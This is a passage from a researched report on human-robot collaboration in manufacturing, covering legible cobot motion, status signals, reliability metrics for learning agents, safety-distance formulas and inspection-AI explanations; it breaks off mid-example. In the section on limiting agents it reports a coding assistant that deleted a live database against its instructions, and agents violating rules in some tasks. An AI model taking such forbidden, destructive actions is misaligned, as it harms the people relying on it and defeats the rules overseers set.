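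This is a difficulty with industrial arms, which have joints in places where people don't. In the experiment by Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch described earlier, 11 participants wrongly said that the cobot's movement was faulty because it did not go straight to the target. The curve came only from the way the joints had to fold. One participant thought that the robot was "faking" a move towards the wrong target, and others believed that it made up its mind at the last moment. People can therefore mistake a mechanical bend for a signal. Later experiments by other teams have found that a straight movement can show intent as well as a curved one, depending on how human-like the robot is. Cobot makers would therefore be unwise to copy the exaggerated curve without testing it on the people who will work with the robot.

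### Working beside a legible arm

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) had 18 people fill tea orders with the robot HERB, rather than watch a robot on video. HERB fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant gathered the ingredients that went with that colour. Participants could therefore start sooner if they recognised early which cup the robot was reaching for. Everyone worked with three kinds of movement, all of the same duration. Besides the predictable and the legible path, there was a "functional" one, which reached the cup without hitting anything but took whatever route the planning software found. The researchers deliberately chose the least legible of several such routes, to represent the poor results this kind of planning can produce by chance.

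The most important order was the one in which the cups stood close together. Participants worked out the right cup 33% faster with the legible path than with the predictable one, and 17 of the 18 were faster with it. They took by far the longest with the functional path. When the cups stood far apart, the legible and predictable paths worked equally well, as the formula implies.

The total time for the order was a little shorter with the legible path, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the video recordings, some people who had guessed the cup early hesitated while gathering the ingredients and looked back at the robot to make sure. To raise output through legible movement, a plant would need workers to trust their first reading of it, and that trust presumably takes longer than a laboratory session to develop.

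Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible path overall. They also tended to rate it as more predictable, and some described the straight path as inefficient. But when 16 other people compared the two paths online, without having to guess the goal, they chose the straight path as the one they had expected about 70% of the time. So a worker who calls a cobot's movements predictable in a survey may mean that she finds the cobot easy to work with.

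The functional path did not frighten people much. Most kept working while the arm was moving, and their main complaint was that they couldn't coordinate with it. One said the robot "tricked me". Dragan and colleagues suggest that functional movement may be good enough for repetitive factory work where everyone's role is fixed in advance. That is true of an arm that always puts the same part in the same place, but not at a bench where an inspection score determines, board by board, which of two nearby places the arm goes to.

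### Speed, approach and strain

The experiment closest to factory work comes from the German Social Accident Insurance's institute for occupational safety. In *Auswirkung von Autonomie und Geschwindigkeit in der virtuellen Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration* (the effect of autonomy and speed in virtual human-robot collaboration), Koppenborg, Lungfiel and colleagues (2013) had 28 people work with an industrial robot in virtual reality. The robot held up parts for them to inspect and sorted the parts into containers on their instructions, while they also did a separate production task. Each person worked with the robot at both 75 and 140 cm per second. For one group the robot followed a repeating pattern, and for the other it often changed direction and path.

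People who could foresee the movements took 4.3 seconds on average to give a correct inspection answer, and people who couldn't took 4.9. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), so it is only suggestive. When the robot moved faster, ratings of effort rose significantly, from 40.7 to 44.7 on a 100-point scale, and there was weaker evidence that anxiety and perceived danger also rose. *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration* (Koppenborg and co-workers, 2017) also reports that less predictable paths reduced performance and that faster movements raised workload and anxiety. It may rest on the same participants, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

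These numbers matter because the usual way to make a cobot more productive is to speed it up. Ignoring acceleration, an arm takes 1.3 seconds to travel a metre at the slower speed and 0.7 seconds at the faster one. The 0.6 seconds saved equals the time an unpredictable path added to each inspection. A plant that doubled the speed and let the path vary could therefore save no time overall and tire its workers more.

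How a robot slows down also matters. In *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* (2018), participants preferred a large industrial robot that slowed down gradually as it came near them to one that came in faster and braked abruptly. Gradual slowing lets a person see earlier that the robot is going to stop. People also tend to want the arm to move more slowly and stop further away when it is carrying something that looks dangerous. A plant whose robots move in these ways still needs safety distances and protective stops.

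Strain also shows in where people look. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2022), in *Pick the Right Co-Worker*, had 14 people assemble aluminium profiles at a desk while an assistant brought them parts. Each participant worked in three arrangements. In one, the assistant was a human. In another, it was a cobot that gave no information about itself and moved only when the participant pressed a button. In the third, the cobot started by itself when the participant moved on to the next assembly instruction, and a monitor showed what it was doing, such as grasping a particular part. A camera tracked head position to estimate what share of the time each participant spent looking at the assistant.

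By the researchers' measure, participants gave the uninformative cobot 7.8% more attention than the human assistant. They gave the cobot less attention when it was informative, meaning that it showed its status. Participants with experience of robots gave the cobot about 5% less attention than novices did. The median workload score was 56.7 with the human, 52.5 with the uninformative cobot and 40.3 with the informative one. Among the eight novices, the median trust score fell from 34.5 with the human to 24.5 with the uninformative cobot. With the informative cobot, their trust no longer differed significantly from their trust in the human.

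Physiological measurements partly supported these findings. Heart-rate measures, which the researchers used as a sign of mental effort, improved when the cobot gave feedback. But skin conductance, a sign of stress, was higher with a cobot than with a human assistant, even for people who had worked with robots before, so a status display did not make the cobot as easy to be near as a human colleague.

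The display may not explain all of these results, because the informative cobot also worked with more autonomy and required much less button-pressing, either of which could have lowered the workload. The participants were also students and staff of the laboratory, which is typical of the field. Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022), in *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, reviewed 61 experiments in which people shared a space with a robot. Leaving out four very large samples, they found about 21 participants per study, with an average age of 27, and only 13 papers reported how much experience with cobots the participants had. Most of the experiments examined how the robot affected trust, workload or anxiety, and few tested whether those states changed how well the work got done.

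### Signals added to the movement

Even a very legible path gives the assembler no information before the arm starts, and it doesn't show why the arm has stopped or what it will do after the current board. Engineers add signals to provide this information.

| Signal | What it can convey | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured status light | Whether the machine is running, waiting or faulty | Where the machine is going, and when |
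| Light strip used as a turn indicator | Which side a mobile robot will turn to | How soon and how sharply |
| Path projected on the floor or bench | The area the robot is about to use | What it will do when it gets there |
| Hologram in an augmented-reality headset | The target, the planned path, or what the robot's software has understood | Everything, for anyone not wearing a headset |
| Eyes or arrows on a display | The direction of the next target | How far away the target is |
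| Sound or speech | That something has happened, even to someone looking elsewhere | Often which machine it came from |

A status light is cheap and visible from across a hall, but workers have to learn what its colours mean. Projecting the robot's route onto the floor requires less learning and works for everyone nearby without any equipment to wear, but strong daylight can wash out the projection and a misplaced pallet can hide it. Augmented reality can show the most, because a headset can display an arm's whole planned movement in the air before it happens.

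People follow another person's gaze almost automatically, so robot eyes that look at the next target should draw a worker's attention there with little effort on her part. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch tested this with eye-tracking glasses. The cobot's display showed eyes, arrows or nothing, and the eyes or arrows turned to the target one second before the arm moved. With the eyes, people first looked at the correct target after 2.9 seconds on average, clearly sooner than the 3.3 seconds with a blank display. With the arrows they took 3.0 seconds, which was not reliably better than the blank display.

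The earlier glance did not lead to an earlier decision. In the last block of trials, people shown the eyes selected the target after 3.9 seconds and people without any cue after 4.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workload and trust did not differ between the groups either. Some participants could not tell whether the eyes meant the front or the back row of targets, and the researchers think that people who had already spotted the target waited for the arm to confirm it. Participants in the tea experiment similarly lost part of their head start by looking back to check.

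Of the 28 people who had a cue, 20 said they never used it or used it only sometimes. People who looked at the display more often made faster predictions, but that comparison includes the group with the blank screen, who had no reason to look at it, so it doesn't prove that the cue helped. Earlier studies with the same eyes found faster predictions, but in those studies the eyes stayed fixed on the target. In the new experiment, the eyes turned to the target, followed the arm for 0.6 seconds and then turned back, because the researchers wanted them to seem natural. Some participants were still busy with the tablet when the eyes made their first and most useful movement. Eyes that point at the target and stay there look like the better design for a factory, even if they seem less lifelike.

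### How much to show

An augmented-reality headset can show holograms of nearly anything, which raises the question of how much information to show. San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano (2025) compared three amounts in *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange*. Their 24 participants assembled small buildings from blocks while wearing a HoloLens 2, an augmented-reality headset that also tracks the wearer's gaze. Some of the blocks lay on the robot's side of the table. When participants looked at one of these for 0.6 seconds, the robot arm pushed it across to them.

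In the simplest version, the participant heard a sound when the system had recognised which block she wanted. In the middle version, she also saw the name of the block she was looking at and a hologram of the block the system had identified as her choice. In the fullest version, she also had to look at an "accept" or "reject" button for two seconds before the robot moved.

Participants preferred the middle version, which showed them how the system had interpreted their gaze without making them approve each movement. Seeing the interpretation was useful because the recognition software scored 0.72 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, and a robot that acts on glances will sometimes act on the wrong one. Approving every movement, however, would take time. At two seconds for each of the 1,000 boards in a shift, workers would spend more than half an hour looking at buttons to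 confirm.

The result fits well with the experiment by Lagomarsino and colleagues, in which people found it least straining to work with a cobot that showed what it was doing and kept working. But the result concerns preferences, and most of the 24 participants had worked with cobots before. The robot also moved at only about 25 cm per second, a third of the slower speed that Koppenborg and colleagues used. At production speed, a worker who sees from the hologram that the system has misread her has much less time to respond.

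San Martin and colleagues cite other work in which augmented reality had a more direct benefit, such as a study of people and robots sorting construction waste, where accuracy improved by 10 to 15%. They also cite a comparison of sound, visual and combined displays in a shared workspace, which found that all were suitable for safe work but that people experienced them differently. Drawing on this, they used sounds to catch attention and holograms to explain, which seems sensible where people spend most of the shift looking at their own hands.

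### When signals mislead

A signal can fail simply because nobody has attention to spare for it. Participants in the robot-eyes experiment also had to finish a memory task against the clock, and they rated the time pressure at 15.7 out of 20. The researchers suspect that this is one reason so many ignored the cues. An assembler also works against the clock while dealing with flags from the inspection AI and messages from the scheduling agent, and a cobot that lights up and chimes for every ordinary handover adds to these demands. A legible movement doesn't, because she is already watching the arm. This is a good reason to convey as much as possible through movement and save added signals for what movement can't show, such as an unusual destination or a delay.

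Lights fail more often because they are ambiguous. Flashing amber might mean "about to move" on one supplier's mobile robot and "waiting for parts" on another's cobot, so a worker who moves between benches has to remember which robot uses which meaning. If she guesses wrong, she either steps in front of a robot that is about to set off or waits for one that isn't. The front and back rows in the eyes experiment caused the same problem, because the eyes pointed accurately but in a direction that contained two targets. Engineers can test for this before installation by listing the places the arm might go next and checking whether the signal looks different for each.

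A signal can also contradict the movement. When Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch made their cues point the wrong way, predictions did not get noticeably worse, but hardly anyone was relying on the cues. A worker who had stopped watching the arm after six months of correct signals would be in a much worse position. Such contradictions are easy to create by accident. If the display gets its target from the planning software when the job starts, and the arm's controller receives a correction half a second later, the displayed eyes will still point to the old target. It is safer for the display and the controller to read the target from the same source, so that neither can change without the other.

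Finally, a signal can become false if the plan changes after it appears. An earlier announcement gives the worker more time to prepare but also leaves more time for the plan to change. Suppose an announcement three seconds ahead saves the assembler two seconds when the plan holds, but the plan changes in one case out of five and she then loses six seconds because she has laid out the wrong connectors. On average she gains 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6, or 0.4 seconds per board. If the cobot waits until one second ahead, she saves only one second when the plan holds, but if the plan now changes in just one case out of fifty, she gains an average of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 6, or 0.86 seconds per board.

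The right moment for a robot to announce its next move depends on when its plan becomes firm. At the electronics workstation, the inspection AI scores the board before the cobot lifts it, so the cobot can show its target right away. A mobile robot that keeps rerouting around people can reliably project only the next metre or two of its path. If a plan changes after the announcement, the worker needs to see the old signal cancelled, not just replaced, because she may have looked away after seeing it and already be acting on it.

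## Consistent and limited behaviour in agents that learn

A cobot that runs a fixed program can announce its next move early, because the same inputs always lead to the same move. Many newer agents learned their behaviour from examples. A language model turns a fault code into advice, or a robot's control software turns a camera image into arm movements, using a rule that no engineer wrote. Such an agent can be right most of the time and still surprise the people beside it, because they can't predict from its average accuracy which jobs it will get wrong, or whether it will do an identical job the same way tomorrow.

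### Why the same job can turn out differently

A language model builds its answer one short piece of text at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the software picks an unlikely piece. If a maintenance assistant gives "replace the bearing" a probability of 60% and "check the alignment" 40%, two technicians who ask the same question may get different advice. Small differences add up because an agent makes many choices in a row. An agent that repeats each of 20 choices with 99% probability repeats the whole sequence only 82% of the time.

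Turning the temperature down to zero makes the software always pick the most likely next piece of text, but answers can still vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The order can depend on how many other customers are using the server. When two options are nearly tied, the difference can change which one the software picks.

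Small changes in the input can have a similar effect. If the day shift asks the agent to "cancel" a work order and the night shift asks it to "close it out", it may handle only one of the phrases correctly. Robots that work from camera images are also sensitive to changes in light. *RobustVLA* (2025) describes tests in which real robot arms descended straight towards the table when shadows changed how deep the scene looked to the software. A learned agent is trained on only a limited range of conditions, and nothing guarantees that it will behave sensibly outside that range.

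Software updates can make a worker's experience out of date. They are especially hard to notice when a plant rents a language model over the internet, because the provider may replace the version it runs while the name on the screen stays the same.

### Outcome, sequence and cost

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, propose twelve measures of an agent's reliability, drawing on how engineers judge aircraft and nuclear plants. Four of them concern consistency, meaning whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. The simplest is outcome consistency:

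outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds at the task. Take an agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 identical runs. Here p is 0.9, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and the score is 0.64.

Two agents that are both right 90% of the time can deserve different scores. An agent that is perfect at nine kinds of job and always fails the tenth scores 1, and the assembler can learn which job it fails and do that one herself. With the agent that scores 0.64, she has to check everything, and its chance of getting ten runs in a row right is only 35%.

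An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy. Testing with few runs also tends to overstate an inconsistent agent's consistency. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% would get all five right 59% of the time and score 1. Five runs would give it 0.71 on average, compared with a true score of 0.64.

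The researchers also corrected the formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where they update their results, their first draft gave a score of zero to any task on which the runs disagreed. The agent that succeeded in 9 of 10 runs would have scored the same as one that succeeded in half of them. The draft's outcome-consistency figures are therefore too low.

Agents can reach the same result by different routes, which matters to anyone who has to follow their work. Suppose a maintenance agent reads the sensor, searches the manual and files a repair order, but on the next run searches the manual before reading the sensor. It took the same kinds of action both times, so it scores 1 for the mix of actions. To score their order, the researchers count the single-step edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence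 and subtract the result from 1. Here two of the three steps need replacing, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

Cost consistency measures how much an agent's use of time, money and computing varies between runs. The researchers divide the standard deviation of each by its average, find the mean of these ratios, and take the exponential of minus that mean. If only time is measured and the agent takes 20 seconds on one run and 40 on the next, the average is 30 seconds, the standard deviation is 10, and the score is exp(−0.33), or about 0.72. A technician waiting at a stopped machine may care more about this score than about the order of the agent's steps.

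### The other dimensions and the results

Besides consistency, Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness (whether performance holds up when conditions change), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail) and safety (whether the agent follows rules and how severe its violations are). "Predictability" here is narrower than a co-worker's ability to foresee what an agent will do. The table gives each measure, its formula in words, and the range of scores among 15 agents on Princeton's tracker. A perfect score on each measure is 1.

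| Measure | How the researchers calculate it | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency of the mix of actions | 1 − average difference between the mixes in two runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency of the order of actions | 1 − average share of steps to edit | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency of cost | exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.68–0.81 |
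| Robustness to tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to changed data formats | Accuracy with changes ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | Accuracy with rewording ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
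| Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², with success as 1 and failure as 0 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| Harm | 1 − average severity of the violations that occurred | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The researchers leave safety out because a rare disaster would barely change the average.

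The tests covered models from early 2024 to mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models handled simulated airline customer service and answered open-ended questions that require web browsing and work with files. Accuracy rose steeply over those two years, while reliability improved little, especially on the open-ended questions, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models before them. From run to run, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies its approach more.

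The most accurate agent succeeded on 80.0% of tasks but scored 0.54 for discrimination, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, so its confidence is almost no help in deciding which answers to check. Agents also coped better with broken tools than with reworded requests, which makes them a poor fit for a factory where each shift uses its own vocabulary.

"Little" is a matter of judgement, since overall scores on the tracker run from 0.69 to 0.87, so the best agent falls short of a perfect score by less than half as much as the worst. None of the tasks was industrial, and AI companies have released stronger models since. The evidence that accuracy and consistency are separate properties is stronger than the evidence of how consistent the newest agents are.

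### Language-model agents on industrial tasks

The main public test for maintenance agents is *AssetOpsBench*, a set of more than 140 questions that Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote at IBM around realistic industrial scenarios. Four specialist agents handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasts and work orders in a simulated plant, and developers have submitted over 500 agents to the public platform. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) argues that many difficulties on this test come from asking a language model to count records or match one list with another. An ordinary database query can do both and gives the same answer every time. A plant can therefore remove some of the variation by having the model interpret the question and conventional software do the counting and matching.

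Planning and process control are harder. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that 88% of the process sequences its agents generated for a modular production system ran successfully and achieved their goal. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) identifies the main weaknesses as controlling processes, coordinating connected ones such as scheduling and quality control, and carrying out long tasks, where each step depends on the physical result of the last. Physical errors are also harder to correct than errors in a report, because a wrongly glued part, for example, may already be inside the product.

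Much scheduling research gives the language model a less direct role. *DScheLLM* (2026) describes a system by Hong and Li in which the model helps shape the rewards from which a separate scheduling algorithm learns. By contrast, it describes a system by Wang and colleagues in which language-model agents reschedule jobs themselves in real time, so any variation in the model's output can reach the shop floor directly.

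The most informative test for a co-worker comes from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a simulated factory that puts wooden blocks on plates, inspects them and sends them off. The agents had to fulfil nine kinds of order, ten times each. The researchers compared three arrangements: a coordinating agent instructing an agent at each station, station agents sending messages to each other, and a single agent running everything.

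| Task | Coordinator | Messaging agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five orders, from simple assembly to reworking a faulty product | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| All blocks at the first assembly station are defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| The first assembly station reports success but places nothing | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| A belt reports success but doesn't move the plate | 100% | 50% | 40% |
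| Average | 87% | 93% | 93% |

The messaging agents and the single agent tie on average, but the single agent has a higher outcome consistency under the Princeton formula (0.89 versus 0.85) because it was unreliable at only one task. A supervisor could tell it to call for help whenever a plate fails to arrive, and otherwise leave it alone.

The coordinator and the messaging agents both completed every routine order, but not always in the same time. When a faulty product had to go back for rework, the coordinator took 141 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6, while the messaging agents took 468 seconds, with a standard deviation of 377. A worker who packs the finished plates could plan around the coordinator's timing but not the messaging agents'.

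The researchers ran a fairly small open model, Gemma 4, on a single workstation, and stronger models might do better. They also simulated the whole factory, without sensor noise or network delays, so behaviour in a real factory could be less consistent. Reliability testing is also attracting attention outside universities. A conference in Beijing in December 2026 held a forum on it, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026).

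### Robots that learn to move

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and produces motor commands. Engineers don't have to program each task, but they can't look up the path the arm will take.

Robots' success rates under changed conditions have improved quickly. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests simulated robots that handle objects on a table, varying conditions such as the camera, light, layout and wording of the instructions. The model OpenVLA succeeded in 15.6% of attempts, and in only 0.8% when the camera had moved. A refined version, OpenVLA-OFT, reached 69.6%, but only 31.9% when the arm started from a different position. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer models, π0.5 and VLANeXt, had reached 85.7% and 83.9% by 2026.

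Higham and colleagues then looked only at the successful attempts, to see whether the robot still moved as it had before the change. With the camera moved, π0.5 and VLANeXt succeeded about equally often in the tasks that test spatial understanding (69.7% and 68.0%). But π0.5's successful attempts took 22.5% longer than normal, and its gripper opened and closed 37.8% more. For VLANeXt the increases were 4.2% and 2.5%. In one of π0.5's successes, the robot dropped the bowl and picked it up again.

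Moving the camera also made the time each attempt took less consistent. The spread rose by 142% for π0.5 and 58% for VLANeXt, and it widened for every model and group of tasks in the study. Some other changes, such as different lighting, narrowed the spread in places, possibly because clumsy attempts that the robot used to rescue now failed and so dropped out of the comparison. An assembler who times her work to the handovers would notice all of this, even if the plant's records show a success.

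These were simulations, and tests with real robots are smaller. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a learned control program called ACT folded a towel with a success rate of 0.60 over three runs of five attempts each. When researchers switched off the light inside the test enclosure, leaving only the room lights, the rate fell to 0.07, equivalent to a drop from nine successes in 15 to one. In the real-world tests in *DAM-VLA* (2026), an older model called CogACT succeeded at 65.7% of pick-and-place attempts in familiar conditions and 60.0% in unfamiliar ones. With only 80 attempts in total, that gap could easily be due to chance.

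Conditions are much easier to control in a factory than in a home or on a street. Bolting down the camera and keeping the light constant makes the robot more predictable without any change to its software, but someone then has to treat a moved lamp or a bumped camera as a change to the machine.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Even the best agent on Princeton's tracker broke a rule in about 1% of tasks, which would mean about ten violations in a shift of 1,000 tasks. That rate would be unacceptable for the safety guard on a press, so plants also limit agents with external measures that work whatever the model does.

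The simplest way to limit an agent is to give it a fixed list of permitted actions. An instruction is weaker, because the model may not follow it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Without a command for deleting databases, the assistant could not have deleted it that way. In the Siemens experiment, software checked the state of the factory before each decision and offered the agents only actions that were physically possible at that moment, so no agent could start an inspection before a plate was in the inspection station.

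Such a list excludes impossible actions but still allows pointless ones. When all the blocks at the first station were defective, the coordinating agent usually kept sending plates back and forth between assembly and inspection, which the list permitted, until time ran out after about 17 minutes. A limit on repetition would have helped, such as requiring the agent to call a person after three failed inspections of the same order.

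Approval steps check an agent's proposal before it is carried out, and the check can be automated. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), which covers faults in process plants, one agent proposes corrective actions, another tests them in a simulation of the plant, and a third decides whether they are safe. If they aren't, the system sends back the reasons and asks for a new proposal. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) applies a similar filter to machines that process long sheets of material from one roll to another. A language model can propose new controller settings, but they reach the machine only after passing a test in simulation. The system logs the settings along with the model's stated reasoning, which may differ from what actually caused the proposal.

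A simulation catches only the problems it can represent, so it would probably miss a belt that reports success without moving anything. Human approval takes time for every item. To avoid this, Köhle and colleagues suggest that the agent write the whole production sequence in advance and test it in simulation, so that an engineer would approve it only once. The factory would then run a fixed program. But it couldn't respond to faults that nobody foresaw, and responding to such faults was the main reason for having agents control the machines live.

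An agent can also pass a job to a person when it is unsure. This works only if the agent tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose an assistant would get 80 of 100 questions right, but skips the 20 it is least confident about. If its confidence is uninformative, it skips right and wrong answers alike and is still right only 80% of the time. If its confidence is perfectly informative, it gets all 80 remaining questions right. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. On the open-ended questions, most agents became somewhat more accurate when they skipped the tasks they were unsure of. On the customer-service tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 made even modest gains. Before relying on this approach, a plant should test whether it makes the agent more accurate on the plant's own jobs.

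Version control deals with silent updates. The plant fixes the version of the model, its instructions and its tool list, and changes them only on a date that workers know about. This is easiest when the model runs on the plant's own computers, as in the Siemens experiment. With a rented model, the plant may have to rely on repeating a standard set of test tasks. Rabanser and colleagues recommend re-running tests at regular intervals anyway, because the data and tools around an agent also change.

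The test needs enough runs to show whether the agent has changed. Suppose an update lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 80%. The updated agent would typically succeed eight times in ten runs, but an unchanged agent would succeed eight times or fewer about a quarter of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a change. With 100 runs, an unchanged agent would succeed 80 times or fewer in only about one test in 500.

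### Safety controllers and distance

A machine that can injure somebody needs a stricter kind of limit. Industrial robots have a *safety controller*, a separate control system that monitors speed, force and position and stops the arm if it goes beyond a set value. Its rules are few and fixed, so engineers can examine and certify it in a way that isn't yet possible for a learned model. The limits apply to any movement the vision-language-action model proposes. If shadows mislead the model and the arm heads for the table, the limits on position or force should stop it. However, the controller can't detect that the arm has picked up the wrong board, because that movement can stay within all the limits.

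For robots that must stop before anyone reaches them, the controller needs to know how much distance is enough. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 international specification for collaborative robots, gives a formula, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has absorbed the specification's content. With constant speeds the formula is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

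S is the smallest allowed distance between the person and the robot. v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it travels while braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach before the sensor detects the person, and Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

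For example, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the specification's default when the person's actual speed is not measured. The robot moves towards her at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop.

- The person walks for 0.4 seconds and covers 0.64 m.
- The robot keeps moving for the 0.1 seconds before it reacts and covers 0.10 m.
- It covers another 0.15 m while braking.

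That makes 0.89 m before the margins C and Z, and the person's walking accounts for nearly three quarters of it. If a scanner near the floor detects only legs, the margin for an outstretched arm can add 0.85 m or more, which would bring the total to about 1.7 m.

Raising the robot's speed increases the required distance by more than the extra distance the robot itself travels, because a faster robot takes longer to stop and the person keeps walking meanwhile. At 0.75 and 1.4 m/s, the two speeds that Koppenborg and colleagues compared, a robot that brakes as hard as the one in the example needs 0.68 m and 1.27 m respectively, again before margins. A plant that speeds up its robots may therefore have to move its workers further back.

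An assembler who takes boards from a cobot's gripper has to stand much closer than the separation distance, so limits on the cobot's force and speed have to protect her during the handover. That distance is more useful for larger robots and for the parts of a cobot's path away from her, where it can move faster.

### What the limits cost

Limits can prevent good behaviour as well as bad. In the Siemens experiment, the coordinating agent got round the broken belt in all ten runs by sending the plates the other way, which nobody had programmed it to do. If an engineer had allowed only clockwise movement, to make the plates easier to follow, the agent could not have finished the order. The researchers also set the sampling temperature to 0.3 instead of zero so that the agents would try different remedies in different runs.

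Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency isn't always desirable, and suggest not measuring the consistency of action sequences where varied approaches are useful. They also argue that the more an agent does without human review, the more reliable it needs to be. In a factory, a diagnostic agent could therefore look through its data in a different order each time with little harm, as long as a technician checks the conclusion. The order in which boards arrive at a bench should vary much less, because somebody has laid out the parts to match.

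Safety limits can also disrupt work through *protective stops*, in which the safety controller halts the robot but lets it continue afterwards. Suppose a cobot normally hands over a board every five seconds, and one time in 15 a stop adds six seconds. The average rises only to 5.4 seconds, which looks negligible in the production figures, but the assembler can no longer rely on a gap of known length to fit a connector. The stops may also seem random to her, because a colleague walking past behind her can trigger the scanner without her seeing it.

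A plant that makes the zone smaller to avoid such stops gives up the protection. Moving the walkway or marking the zone's edge on the floor is better. The robot can also slow down gradually as somebody approaches, which people in the meat-processing experiment preferred. It then needs less distance and often doesn't have to stop.

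## How an agent produces its reasons and whether they are true

A protective stop is easy to explain because the safety controller follows a written rule and somebody came too close. An inspection AI computes its score through millions of multiplications, so there is no such rule to show the assembler. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su et al., 2026) lists this opacity among the main gaps between current AI and what factories need. To explain a score to her, engineers usually run a second calculation on the model or have a language model write a few sentences. This second step can go wrong even when the score is right, so she may get a false reason for a correct verdict.

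### Heatmaps on inspection images

A *heatmap* colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. Heatmaps are a common kind of explanation in industrial defect detection, according to *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (2026). The assembler might see a photo of her board with a red patch over one solder joint.

A popular method called Grad-CAM starts from the network's *feature maps*. Each of these is a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly some learned pattern, such as a bright curved edge, appears in each part of the image. For every feature map, the software works out how much the "faulty" score would rise if the numbers in the map rose slightly, and averages this over the grid. That average is the map's weight, α, and

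heatmap = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + ...)

where A₁, A₂ and so on are the feature maps. Suppose a network has only two, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At the upper left joint their values are 8 and 5, so the heatmap there is 4 − 1 = 3. At the lower right joint they are 0 and 5, which gives −1, and the software sets it to zero. It then stretches the grid to the size of the photo, and the patch appears over the upper left joint.

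The stretching makes the patch look more precise than it is. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested one network whose final grid was two by two, so its heatmap could at best point to a quarter of the image. Grad-CAM also gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, although a pattern may matter at a joint but not at the edge of the board.

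Another method, RISE, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of the image, records the network's score, and repeats this thousands of times. The heatmap is the average of the masks, each weighted by its score, so regions that tend to be visible when the score is high appear red. Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image. If the network needed five milliseconds for each, one heatmap would take 20 seconds, too long for a bench where a board arrives every five seconds. Half-hidden boards are also unlike anything in the network's training data, so it may react to the masks themselves.

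### Credit for each sensor reading

A *feature attribution* divides a model's prediction, such as the risk that a part will be scrapped, among the model's inputs. The standard method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

| Vibration | Temperature | Predicted scrap risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5% |
| High | Normal | 12% |
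| Normal | High | 8% |
| High | High | 25% |

A part comes through with both readings high. Its risk is 20 points above the baseline, and the question is how many of those points belong to each reading. If vibration goes up first, it adds 7 points (from 5% to 12%), and temperature then adds 13. If temperature goes up first, it adds 3 points and vibration then adds 17. The *Shapley value* of a reading is its average contribution over all possible orders, so

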